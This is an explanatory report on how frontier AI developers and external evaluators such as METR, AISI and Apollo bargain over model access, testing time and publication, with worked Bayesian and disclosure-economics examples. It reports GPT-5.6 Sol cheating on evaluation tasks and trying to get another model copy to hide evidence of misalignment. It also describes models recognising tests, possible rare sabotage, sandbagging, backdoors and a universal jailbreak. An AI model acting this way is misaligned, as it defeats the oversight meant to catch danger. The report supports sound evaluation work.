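# Bargaining over access to frontier AI models for safety evaluation

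## The parties, their private information and what they exchange

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train these models and test new ones for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. External evaluators, including nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes, also test some of the models. They depend on the developers for access, which covers the versions of the model, internals, documents, staff, computing power and time that an evaluator is allowed to use. Developers mostly decide who gets access and on what terms. Evaluators have things that developers want in return, so the two sides bargain, each without knowing everything the other knows.

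In 2026, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, test a model called GPT-5.6 Sol before release. In a June post, METR (2026) said OpenAI had supplied the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI also provided a technical setup guide and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication.

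METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks on which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating. Counting those attempts as failures, METR's usual practice, gave about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

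The public received little beyond the post. In a footnote, METR said that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review only for confidentiality, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But METR warned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

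### What each party wants, knows and can offer

| Party | What it wants | What it alone knows | What it can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Credible support for its safety claims; help in finding flaws; protection of its secrets | How it trained the model; what its internal tests found; when it plans to release | The model, documents, staff time, computing power |
| Private evaluator | Early and deep access; freedom to publish; a reputation for independence | Its unpublished tests; how strictly it will judge an ambiguous result | Expertise, different methods, credibility |
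| Government tester | Warning of threats to national security; evidence for policy | Classified information about threats and the people behind them | Tests that draw on that information; feedback on safeguards |

Developers give several reasons for inviting outsiders. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. An evaluator can examine the confidential evidence and publish a reasoned conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes more technical uses in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), where it says that outsiders can confirm that a developer's own tests support its claims, try different methods on the same question, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

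A developer has to weigh these benefits against the risk of losing its secrets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sorted the dangers into seven categories, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. They describe a standoff in which developers restrict access for security reasons while evaluators lack the information they need. Google supported the project and staff of frontier developers took part in its workshops, so it is better evidence of what worries developers than of how often such losses occur.

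Private evaluators want access because public material leaves too much out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers of a developer's published results rarely learn the precise test conditions, or whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings. METR says it runs its evaluations to understand what the models can do and to try out arrangements for third-party testing. The second purpose helps explain why it might accept terms that fall short of what it would want in a permanent system.

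An evaluator's private information is valuable too. If a developer sees the test questions in advance, it can train a model to do well on them, deliberately or not, which makes the score less meaningful. How strictly an evaluator will judge results is harder to write down than its questions. The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same data, and the gap between 11 hours and 270 hours came from how that data was scored. METR had a standard rule for that case, but no rule exists yet for stranger results, so a developer has to guess how the evaluator will interpret them.

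Government testers have information that companies and nonprofits cannot easily get. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that working out how a model might contribute to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, acknowledges that developers may lack the data or expertise to test in classified areas. In return, governments learn early what the models can do, which AISI counts among the main benefits of testing.

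Voluntary testing of this kind dates from 2023. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past evaluations, the earliest of which is a March 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude made in partnership with their developers. AISI began building its team in November 2023, the month of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in November 2024 it published its first joint test with AISI, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation by US, UK AI Safety*. The arrangements deepened in autumn 2026, when several companies pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic gave a METR team access close to that of its own employees.

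### Hidden facts and hidden actions

Economists call information asymmetric when one party to a dealing knows something relevant that another does not. The gap between AI developers and everyone else is wide. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry, with too little public information about training data, security practices and testing before release. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates how developers, testers and regulators interact. Each simulated developer has private information about its internal test results and how it divides its research spending, which a transparency rule would partly expose. The simulation is meant to trace which gaps in knowledge matter most, not to provide a numerical forecast.

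Private information causes two problems that call for different remedies. The first, adverse selection, comes from facts that are already true when the parties meet but hidden from one of them. In the textbook case, the used-car market, sellers know whether their cars are sound and buyers do not. Buyers therefore offer only an average price, owners of good cars decline to sell at that price, and the cars left on the market are disproportionately bad.

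In model testing, the developer's private information is what it has already learned about its model. OpenAI knew of internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR learned of these incidents because OpenAI chose to report them, and it gave the company credit for doing so. An evaluator that can only query the model from outside cannot tell whether such a list is complete. If developers with worse incidents report less, or invite no evaluators, the models that outsiders examine will look safer than the models they don't examine.

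Selection can also affect evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and a company that could tell strict evaluators from lenient ones would be tempted to pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standardized terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors.

Moral hazard comes from hidden actions, which one party takes after the agreement and the other cannot observe. For example, a driver with full insurance may take less care, and the insurer cannot see how they drive. AISI faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past the model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. OpenAI then reworked the safeguards and reported that testing by its own outside contractors had confirmed the repair. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state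 of government evals* (2026), AISI was unable to verify the final configuration, although the repair may have been effective.

Evaluators can also be careless in ways that developers cannot see, and a developer that has shared secrets bears much of the resulting harm. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May others had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information. It called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. In an earlier account of its precautions, METR (2026) explained that only the researchers directly involved with an unreleased model know its capabilities, testing schedule and developer, and that they refer to it by a codename. Developers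 cannot easily check whether METR's staff follow this policy.

### What an evaluator can check

The parties can prove some of their private information but not all of it. When METR runs its own tasks on a model, it has the transcripts and can score them again, but when a developer answers a questionnaire about its internal monitoring, METR has only the developer's word. Economists call the first kind hard or verifiable information. They use "cheap talk" for unsupported claims that would be just as easy to make if they were false.

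The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol included both evidence METR could check and evidence it could not, and the checkable evidence was less useful. METR's own measurement gave three incompatible results, so its judgment relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI. Nothing suggests that those scores were wrong, but the case shows that an evaluator can run its own tests and still base its conclusion on the developer's data.

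Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, was one of four evaluators to sign agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces its terms in his blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the findings. An attestation presumably makes a false statement more damaging to OpenAI, but it does not make the statement checkable.

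Brundage and colleagues treat the same distinction as a matter of degree, proposing four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At level one, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at level four they could rule out materially significant deception. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. The level an evaluator can reach depends largely on the depth of its access.

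Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If she is right, better access would help less than its advocates hope, because an auditor needs a definite claim to audit. Her objection is stronger for loss of control than for jailbreaks, where AISI could state exactly what it had broken and how long that took.

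Evaluators can often check evidence that the public cannot. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR drew on staff interviews and on internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

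### What the parties bargain over

Bargaining, in the broad sense, takes place whenever two parties could both gain from an agreement but differ over its terms, even if no price is involved. Donations fund METR, which accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of a model. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so access has value to an evaluator beyond the evaluation itself.

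Little money is involved, so the parties negotiate over the depth and length of access, secrecy and publication. A developer can offer only the finished product, or add versions without safeguards, records of the model's reasoning and conversations with staff. The length of access also varies. In September 2026, METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 through an API, an interface for querying a model remotely (METR, 2026). AISI estimates that standard testing takes one to two weeks and its most intensive testing several weeks, so ten business days is enough for standard testing but would probably cut the most intensive kind short.

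Developers and evaluators have disagreed most openly over publication. Reuters reported in October 2026 (carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that part of the difficulty is that the information a company most wants to protect can also be the information that bears on a model's risks. Anthropic later gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices but kept a right to make narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues observe that the terms rarely become public.

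### Conclusions and decisions

An evaluator may hope to influence both the published assessment's conclusion about a model or company and the developer's decision to release the model, delay it or add safeguards. It has influenced the conclusion if the assessment would have read differently without its contribution, and the decision if the developer would have acted differently. An evaluator can influence one without the other.

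METR contributed to the conclusion on Claude Opus 5.5. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and approved the final version. METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic made that determination itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that findings from external testing were consistent with this.

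By contrast, AISI's work on GPT-5.5 influenced a decision without giving AISI authority over it. OpenAI says AISI's jailbreak led it to change the safeguards, but AISI had no say in whether the repair was good enough for release, and OpenAI had no obligation to heed AISI. AISI does not ask for that authority because it considers the science of testing too young for evaluators to certify that a system is safe.

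An evaluator can also conclude that a company's models may have crossed the company's own threshold for action without settling what the company must do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety policy. METR could publish its doubt, but the response was up to Anthropic.

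## What evaluators are given and how much a test result then shows

When an evaluator reports nothing alarming, the model may be safe, or the evaluator may have lacked the access needed to find the problem. Readers can judge which is more likely only if they know what the developer provided, and until recently the field had no shared way of describing that. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed one that separates what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

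### Access to the model and information about it

External evaluators often get only black-box access, which lets them send the model prompts and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought. Grey-box access also gives them a partial view of the model's workings and lets them fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). White-box access lets them inspect and change the model's activations, which are the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, and set their own training objective.

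Information about a model helps evaluators interpret its behaviour. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a tool for producing diagrams from code. The drawing looks less impressive if the training data contained many like it, as it may have. Charnock and colleagues grade four kinds of information, each from minimal to comprehensive: training data, deployment settings, the developer's own test results and its safety measures. A developer might offer only yes-or-no statements about its own tests, describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and transcripts. OpenAI gave METR a yes-or-no statement, attesting that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

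Charnock and colleagues then combine model access, information and time into three access levels. At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator has black-box access to several versions of the model, including a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests. The evaluator can read the chain of thought and switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. The developer also supplies the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), a list of sensitive topics in the training data, and some details of its safeguards. With this access, the evaluator can find obvious weaknesses and roughly estimate what the model could do without its refusals. But nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only after a particular trigger. The developer's main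 risk at this level is that a malicious evaluator could use the helpful-only model for a cyberattack.

AL2 adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the safety filters' responses, and log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. Log-probabilities reduce the number of queries needed for measurement. If a model would answer a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time, an evaluator with log-probabilities can read that figure from a single query, while an estimate from 100 queries without them would still have a standard error of almost five percentage points. Outsiders can also use log-probabilities to work out design secrets, including a model's size and parts of its architecture. Even so, Charnock and colleagues think developers could feasibly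 provide AL2 today, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic have already shared details of their safeguards and several versions of their filters with AISI and CAISI.

At AL3, evaluators get white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the exact thresholds at which filters act. They can look inside the model for signs of lying or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and try attacks that alter its internal state. This level also exposes the developer most, because activations and gradients (which show how small internal changes would alter the output) can help someone reconstruct parts of the model, and the thresholds would help attackers avoid triggering the filters. The case for AL3 is based on studies of models whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues, writing before the embedded assessments of autumn 2026, knew of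 no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

More of one kind of access does not fully make up for less of another. An evaluator with the entire training dataset would still struggle to find a backdoor by prompting alone, and an evaluator with white-box access for only three days could not use most of that access. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so developers may have privately given evaluators more access than the levels suggest.

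### How long evaluators have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries could be wrong. The table below gives the more precise entries.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Documented period |
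|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI; 3 weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing; access began 4 weeks before release |
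| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers do not disclose how long evaluators had, so these cases may not be typical. They are short by the standard of Charnock and colleagues, who assume at least 20 business days even for AL1, the lowest access level. They take that figure from the EU's code of practice. METR's access to GPT-5 came closest to this minimum. Most of the other tests were too short to qualify even for AL1, whatever the evaluators could do with the model. METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, for example, were half the minimum.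 An evaluator can also get no time before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI, which had tested Claude Mythos 5, did not get to test Mythos 5.1.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given three weeks or less can run the tests they already have but usually lack time to design new ones, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that failed. Longer periods tie up the developer's staff and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during a long test, so the results describe a version that nobody will use.

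SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days (April 2 to 9, 2026), only six of them weekdays. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report accompanying the model, on April 23. SecureBio ran its standard benchmarks, and three of its experts spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model. The newer version scored 52% on a test of practical virology, higher than any human expert who had taken it. SecureBio learned less from tasks that required the model to use biological design tools. OpenAI had turned off its content filter for the test, but the model itself refused so often that few attempts remained to analyze. A helpful-only version, which AL1 includes, would presumably have avoided many of these refusals.

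SecureBio did not systematically test whether users could get around the safeguards, and said it was uncertain how well they would hold against a determined person. AISI did test this, which is how it found its universal jailbreak. With the filter off, GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts in SecureBio's tests than GPT-5.4 had, but GPT-5.4's score included help from its filters, so the difference was weak evidence of how GPT-5.5 would behave once released.

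An evaluator may not be sure which version of a model it is testing. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a version "stated to be the representative launch candidate", so SecureBio was relying on what it was told. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers label every version with an arbitrary code, which would let evaluators and users check that they have the same model without revealing anything about how it works.

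### Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5 with a statement co-written by Apollo. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often produced remarks that it was probably being tested. A model may behave better when its situation looks like a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little without new experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. Apollo gave no formal assessment, and according to the statement, its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

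AISI tested an early version of the same model for three working days and did report a result. It found no case in which the model sabotaged AI safety research. Unlike in Apollo's tests, the model rarely mentioned being evaluated (2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its two predecessors). But when AISI showed it one real conversation and one test and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's silence about being tested was therefore weak evidence that it had not noticed. AISI warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident of escaping detection. It did not estimate how likely its tests were to catch such a model, and readers need such an estimate to judge how reassuring the result is.

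### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a reader initially thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, and suppose the test wrongly flags 5% of models that lack it. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 would not. A test that detects half of the dangerous models would pass the other 50, along with 855 of the harmless ones, so 5.5% of the 905 models that passed would be dangerous. A test that detects 90% would pass only 10 dangerous models and the same 855 harmless ones, which would lower that share to 1.2%.

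In general, if *p* is the initial probability of danger, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the probability that a model with a clean result is dangerous is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If a dangerous model can recognize the test and behave well throughout, the detection rate may fall to the false alarm rate. With both at 5%, the formula gives 10%, the same as the reader's estimate before the test. Apollo thought its preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were close to this situation.

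How deeply evaluators can test a model matters less when a test raises an alarm than when it finds nothing. An alarm from the test that detects half of cases increases the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 53%, and an alarm from the better test increases it to 67%. Evaluators therefore need less access to show that a capability exists than to rule it out. SecureBio could establish in eight days that GPT-5.5 knew more practical virology than its human experts, but could not have shown in that time that the safeguards were sound.

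Repeating a shallow test helps if each run has an independent chance of catching the problem. If two independent tests each detect half of cases and both come back clean, the remaining risk would be 3.0%. But two black-box tests are likely to miss the same things. If the second misses every dangerous model that the first missed, it adds almost no evidence of safety, even if more organizations sign the report.

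### Why a developer might prefer a shallow test

If readers treated every clean result as if it came from the deeper test, they would put the remaining risk after a shallow test at 1.2%, when it is really 5.5%. A shallow test would then reassure them as much as a deep one, while taking less of the developer's staff time, exposing less of its secret information and being easier to pass.

The more likely a developer privately thinks its model is to be dangerous, the more it gains from limiting access. The shallow test misses an extra 40% of dangerous models, so it raises the chance of a clean result by 0.4 times the probability that the model is dangerous. A developer that puts that probability at 2% gains less than one percentage point by choosing the shallow test, while one that puts it at 30% gains 12 points.

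Deeper access can appeal to developers too. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and context would also reduce false alarms, because evaluators could rerun tests and investigate odd results. If the better test raised false alarms for 1% of harmless models and the shallow test for 5%, a developer that thought its model had less than about a 9% chance of being dangerous would be more likely to pass the better test. It might then want deep access even if readers ignored how deep it was, provided that the security risks and the delay did it little harm.

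Readers can allow for the depth of an evaluation only if someone reports it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that AISI had three days for testing and explained why Apollo did not offer an assessment, so a careful reader could give the results less weight. Standard access levels would make such disclosures shorter and easier to compare, but they would not show how often an evaluation detects a problem that is present. Measuring that would require a set of models already known to have the problem.

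### The security costs of deeper access

Developers also have legitimate reasons to limit access. Hurel and colleagues rated how much each of seven kinds of access would contribute to various security risks, giving a "high" rating where an attack would be much harder without that access. In their ratings, the ability to change a model's internals was the most dangerous, since it would let an attacker remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Read-only access to the internals was rated high for theft and accidental exposure. Ordinary querying was among the least risky overall, but it was still rated high for jailbreaks, and a competitor could use large numbers of queries to train an imitation of the model. The ratings draw on published research and consultations with experts. Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical.

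Sharing a model with outsiders has led to at least one leak. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved external researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Anyone who had the weights could run the model without Meta's involvement, and Meta could not take it back.

A developer can give evaluators deep access without handing over the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can use some white-box methods through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers, or they can work on site. Hurel and colleagues recommend further controls, including accounts that expire automatically, security checks on staff, and rules for storing and destroying transcripts. Somebody has to build and run these arrangements, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may lack staff with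 the time or experience.

Protecting confidential information also creates work for evaluators. METR uses codenames, keeps unreleased models to small teams, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and makes a secret copy of its analysis code for each evaluation. New employees practice deflecting sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR's policy also warns staff against confirming that METR does not have access to a model, because someone could work out the truth by elimination, and against betting on public prediction markets on subjects they may have inside knowledge about.

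Some of these rules limit what METR's staff can contribute to public debate. Staff may comment on AI companies using only public information, and outside official communications they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to performing a certain task. Someone who had just seen an unreleased model perform that task could not correct the mistaken public belief that no model can. Keeping each evaluation within a small group presumably also means that fewer colleagues can check the work.

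### Hiding the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer

Hurel and colleagues recommend security controls that include logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing the pattern of their queries. Both help a developer spot theft, but they could also reveal the evaluator's tests to the developer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that most work on secure access has overlooked this risk to the evaluator. They say that a "mutual privacy problem" exists when each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret.

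Even a developer with no interest in the test questions has a reason to monitor the tests, because it needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and protecting what it learns. External tests usually run through an interface on the developer's servers, so the developer could in principle record everything, including the questions. Some companies promise certain customers that they will retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

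An evaluator's methods can be as sensitive as its questions. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars recognized official tests from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, then changed the emission controls. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the software could not have done this so precisely if Volkswagen had known less about the test procedure. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout, so it would not even need to detect the test.

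One argument for showing developers more of an evaluator's methods comes from Anthropic. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find worrying behavior if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. But they would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if evaluators then rediscover some things the developer already knows, because the evaluation would stay more independent.

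A neutral intermediary could protect both sides by seeing everything and telling each party only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Another option is zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a hidden model really produced a certain test score. The proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect only the model, since they assume that the developer can see the whole audit. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will need to become more efficient before they work reliably at scale.

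Secure enclaves come closer to protecting both. An enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware uses a secret key to sign a record of the software it is running. In a step called attestation, a checking service verifies the signature so that each party can confirm the enclave is running only the program they agreed on. The developer sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted. After the program runs, the enclave releases the results to whomever the parties have authorized, then shuts down and erases the rest.

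In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a trial of this method by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and AISI. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of a secret Anthropic model, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of AISI's secret tests. A researcher first wrote the evaluation program using fake versions of both. Each organization then reviewed and approved the program, along with rules for how it could use the inputs and who would see the outputs. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds to move the data and run the test. Reaching agreement took most of the time, and Trask and colleagues identify it as the step to shorten.

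The trial hid the model's weights and the test questions, but not everything that Bucknall and colleagues would want to protect. The researcher could see the model's architecture. Anthropic had to read the evaluation program before approving it, and such a program would reveal much about an evaluator's methods. Larger models would need clusters of chips, and information might leak through the timing of messages between the chips. Because the developer must approve the code in advance, the method would suit a fixed set of questions better than jailbreak testing, where experts change their approach after each answer.

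The US government has since taken up the idea. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (March 2026) says that CAISI and OpenMined will jointly research ways to evaluate AI while keeping the models, data or tests confidential. They will use PySyft, the software from the enclave trial. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes PySyft as letting researchers analyze sensitive data without seeing or copying it. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards and gives AI's effects on the workforce and on productivity as examples of what to measure. The announcement does not commit any developer to putting a frontier model in an enclave.

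## When developers volunteer for testing and what a refusal reveals

Developers may have reasons for keeping evaluators out that are unrelated to how dangerous a model is, such as the risk of theft or a release deadline. But a developer that expects a bad result can give the same reasons. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly in markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. They begin with the argument, called unravelling, that sellers will voluntarily reveal what they know because buyers will treat silence as bad news.

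### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, but only the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say as little as they like but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the box has no label, they should assume it is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best to state the true number.

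The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose models come in four equally likely safety levels, from 1 (the most dangerous) to 4 (the safest), and each developer knows its own model's level. Each developer wants the public to rate its model as highly as possible, and can either admit an evaluator, who will publish the true level, or refuse. If the public at first infers nothing from a refusal, it gives an untested model the average rating, 2.5. Developers at levels 3 and 4 then do better by admitting the evaluator. Now only developers at levels 1 and 2 still refuse, so the rating of an untested model falls to 1.5. Developers at level 2 then gain from a test as well, so only those at level 1 still refuse, and the public can identify their level from the refusal.

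The same result holds for any number of safety levels. If developers at several levels refuse, the public rates them all at the group's average. The safest of them is above that average, so it would rather take the test. This repeats until only developers at the worst level refuse. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. Grossman showed that it holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the same customers again and so has the most to gain from misleading them.

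Readers should treat vague disclosures as they treat silence. If a developer says that outside experts tested its model, but not who they were or how long they had, readers should credit the developer only with the weakest test that fits the description.

Both proofs rest on the strong assumptions that disclosure costs nothing and nobody can lie. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect also verify a seller's claim to have reported everything, but the public cannot verify such a claim from an AI developer. For qualities that are too hard to describe or check, Grossman suggests a warranty against an easily observed later event, such as a car breaking down. Buyers will then distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly accept liability for harm, but that would be a poor substitute for testing if the harm could exceed what the company can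 pay.

### Developers that find testing costly

The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure can stop the unravelling. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that this cost may be the expense of producing and verifying the information, or the commercial value of what the firm gives away. For an AI developer, it would include staff time, delay and the exposure of secrets.

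Suppose these costs are worth 0.6 of a safety level. When the public rates untested models at 2.5, a developer with a level 4 model agrees to a test, because it gets 3.4 after costs. A developer with a level 3 model would get only 2.4, so it refuses. With only levels 1 to 3 untested, the public lowers its rating of untested models to 2, and the level 3 developer now agrees to a test. The rating then falls to 1.5, and the process stops because a developer with a level 2 model would get only 1.4 from a test. Developers with level 1 and level 2 models both refuse testing, and the public cannot tell their models apart.

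The result depends partly on what the public expected. If people had assumed from the start that every refusal came from a level 1 developer, a level 2 developer would have got 1.4 with a test and 1 without, so it would have taken the test. Either outcome can persist once established. Smith proves that when two such outcomes exist, no firm does worse in the one with more silence, so developers have little reason to encourage the more suspicious reading of a refusal. If the public firmly expected every frontier model to get an external test, more developers could therefore agree to testing even if it became no cheaper.

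Developers might also prefer that nobody start volunteering for testing. Disclosure changes which models get high ratings but not the average rating, so developers as a group pay for testing and gain nothing. In the example, they average 2.2 after costs, compared with 2.5 if no model were tested. Without testing, though, the public would lose the information it provides.

When testing has a higher cost, even fairly safe developers refuse it. If a test costs 1.2, a developer at level 3 also refuses, although its model is safer than average. Testing costs more for a developer with unusually valuable secrets, so its refusal may reveal little about its model.

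### Developers that cannot be tested

A firm may also stay silent because it has nothing it can disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), Jung and Kwon found that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

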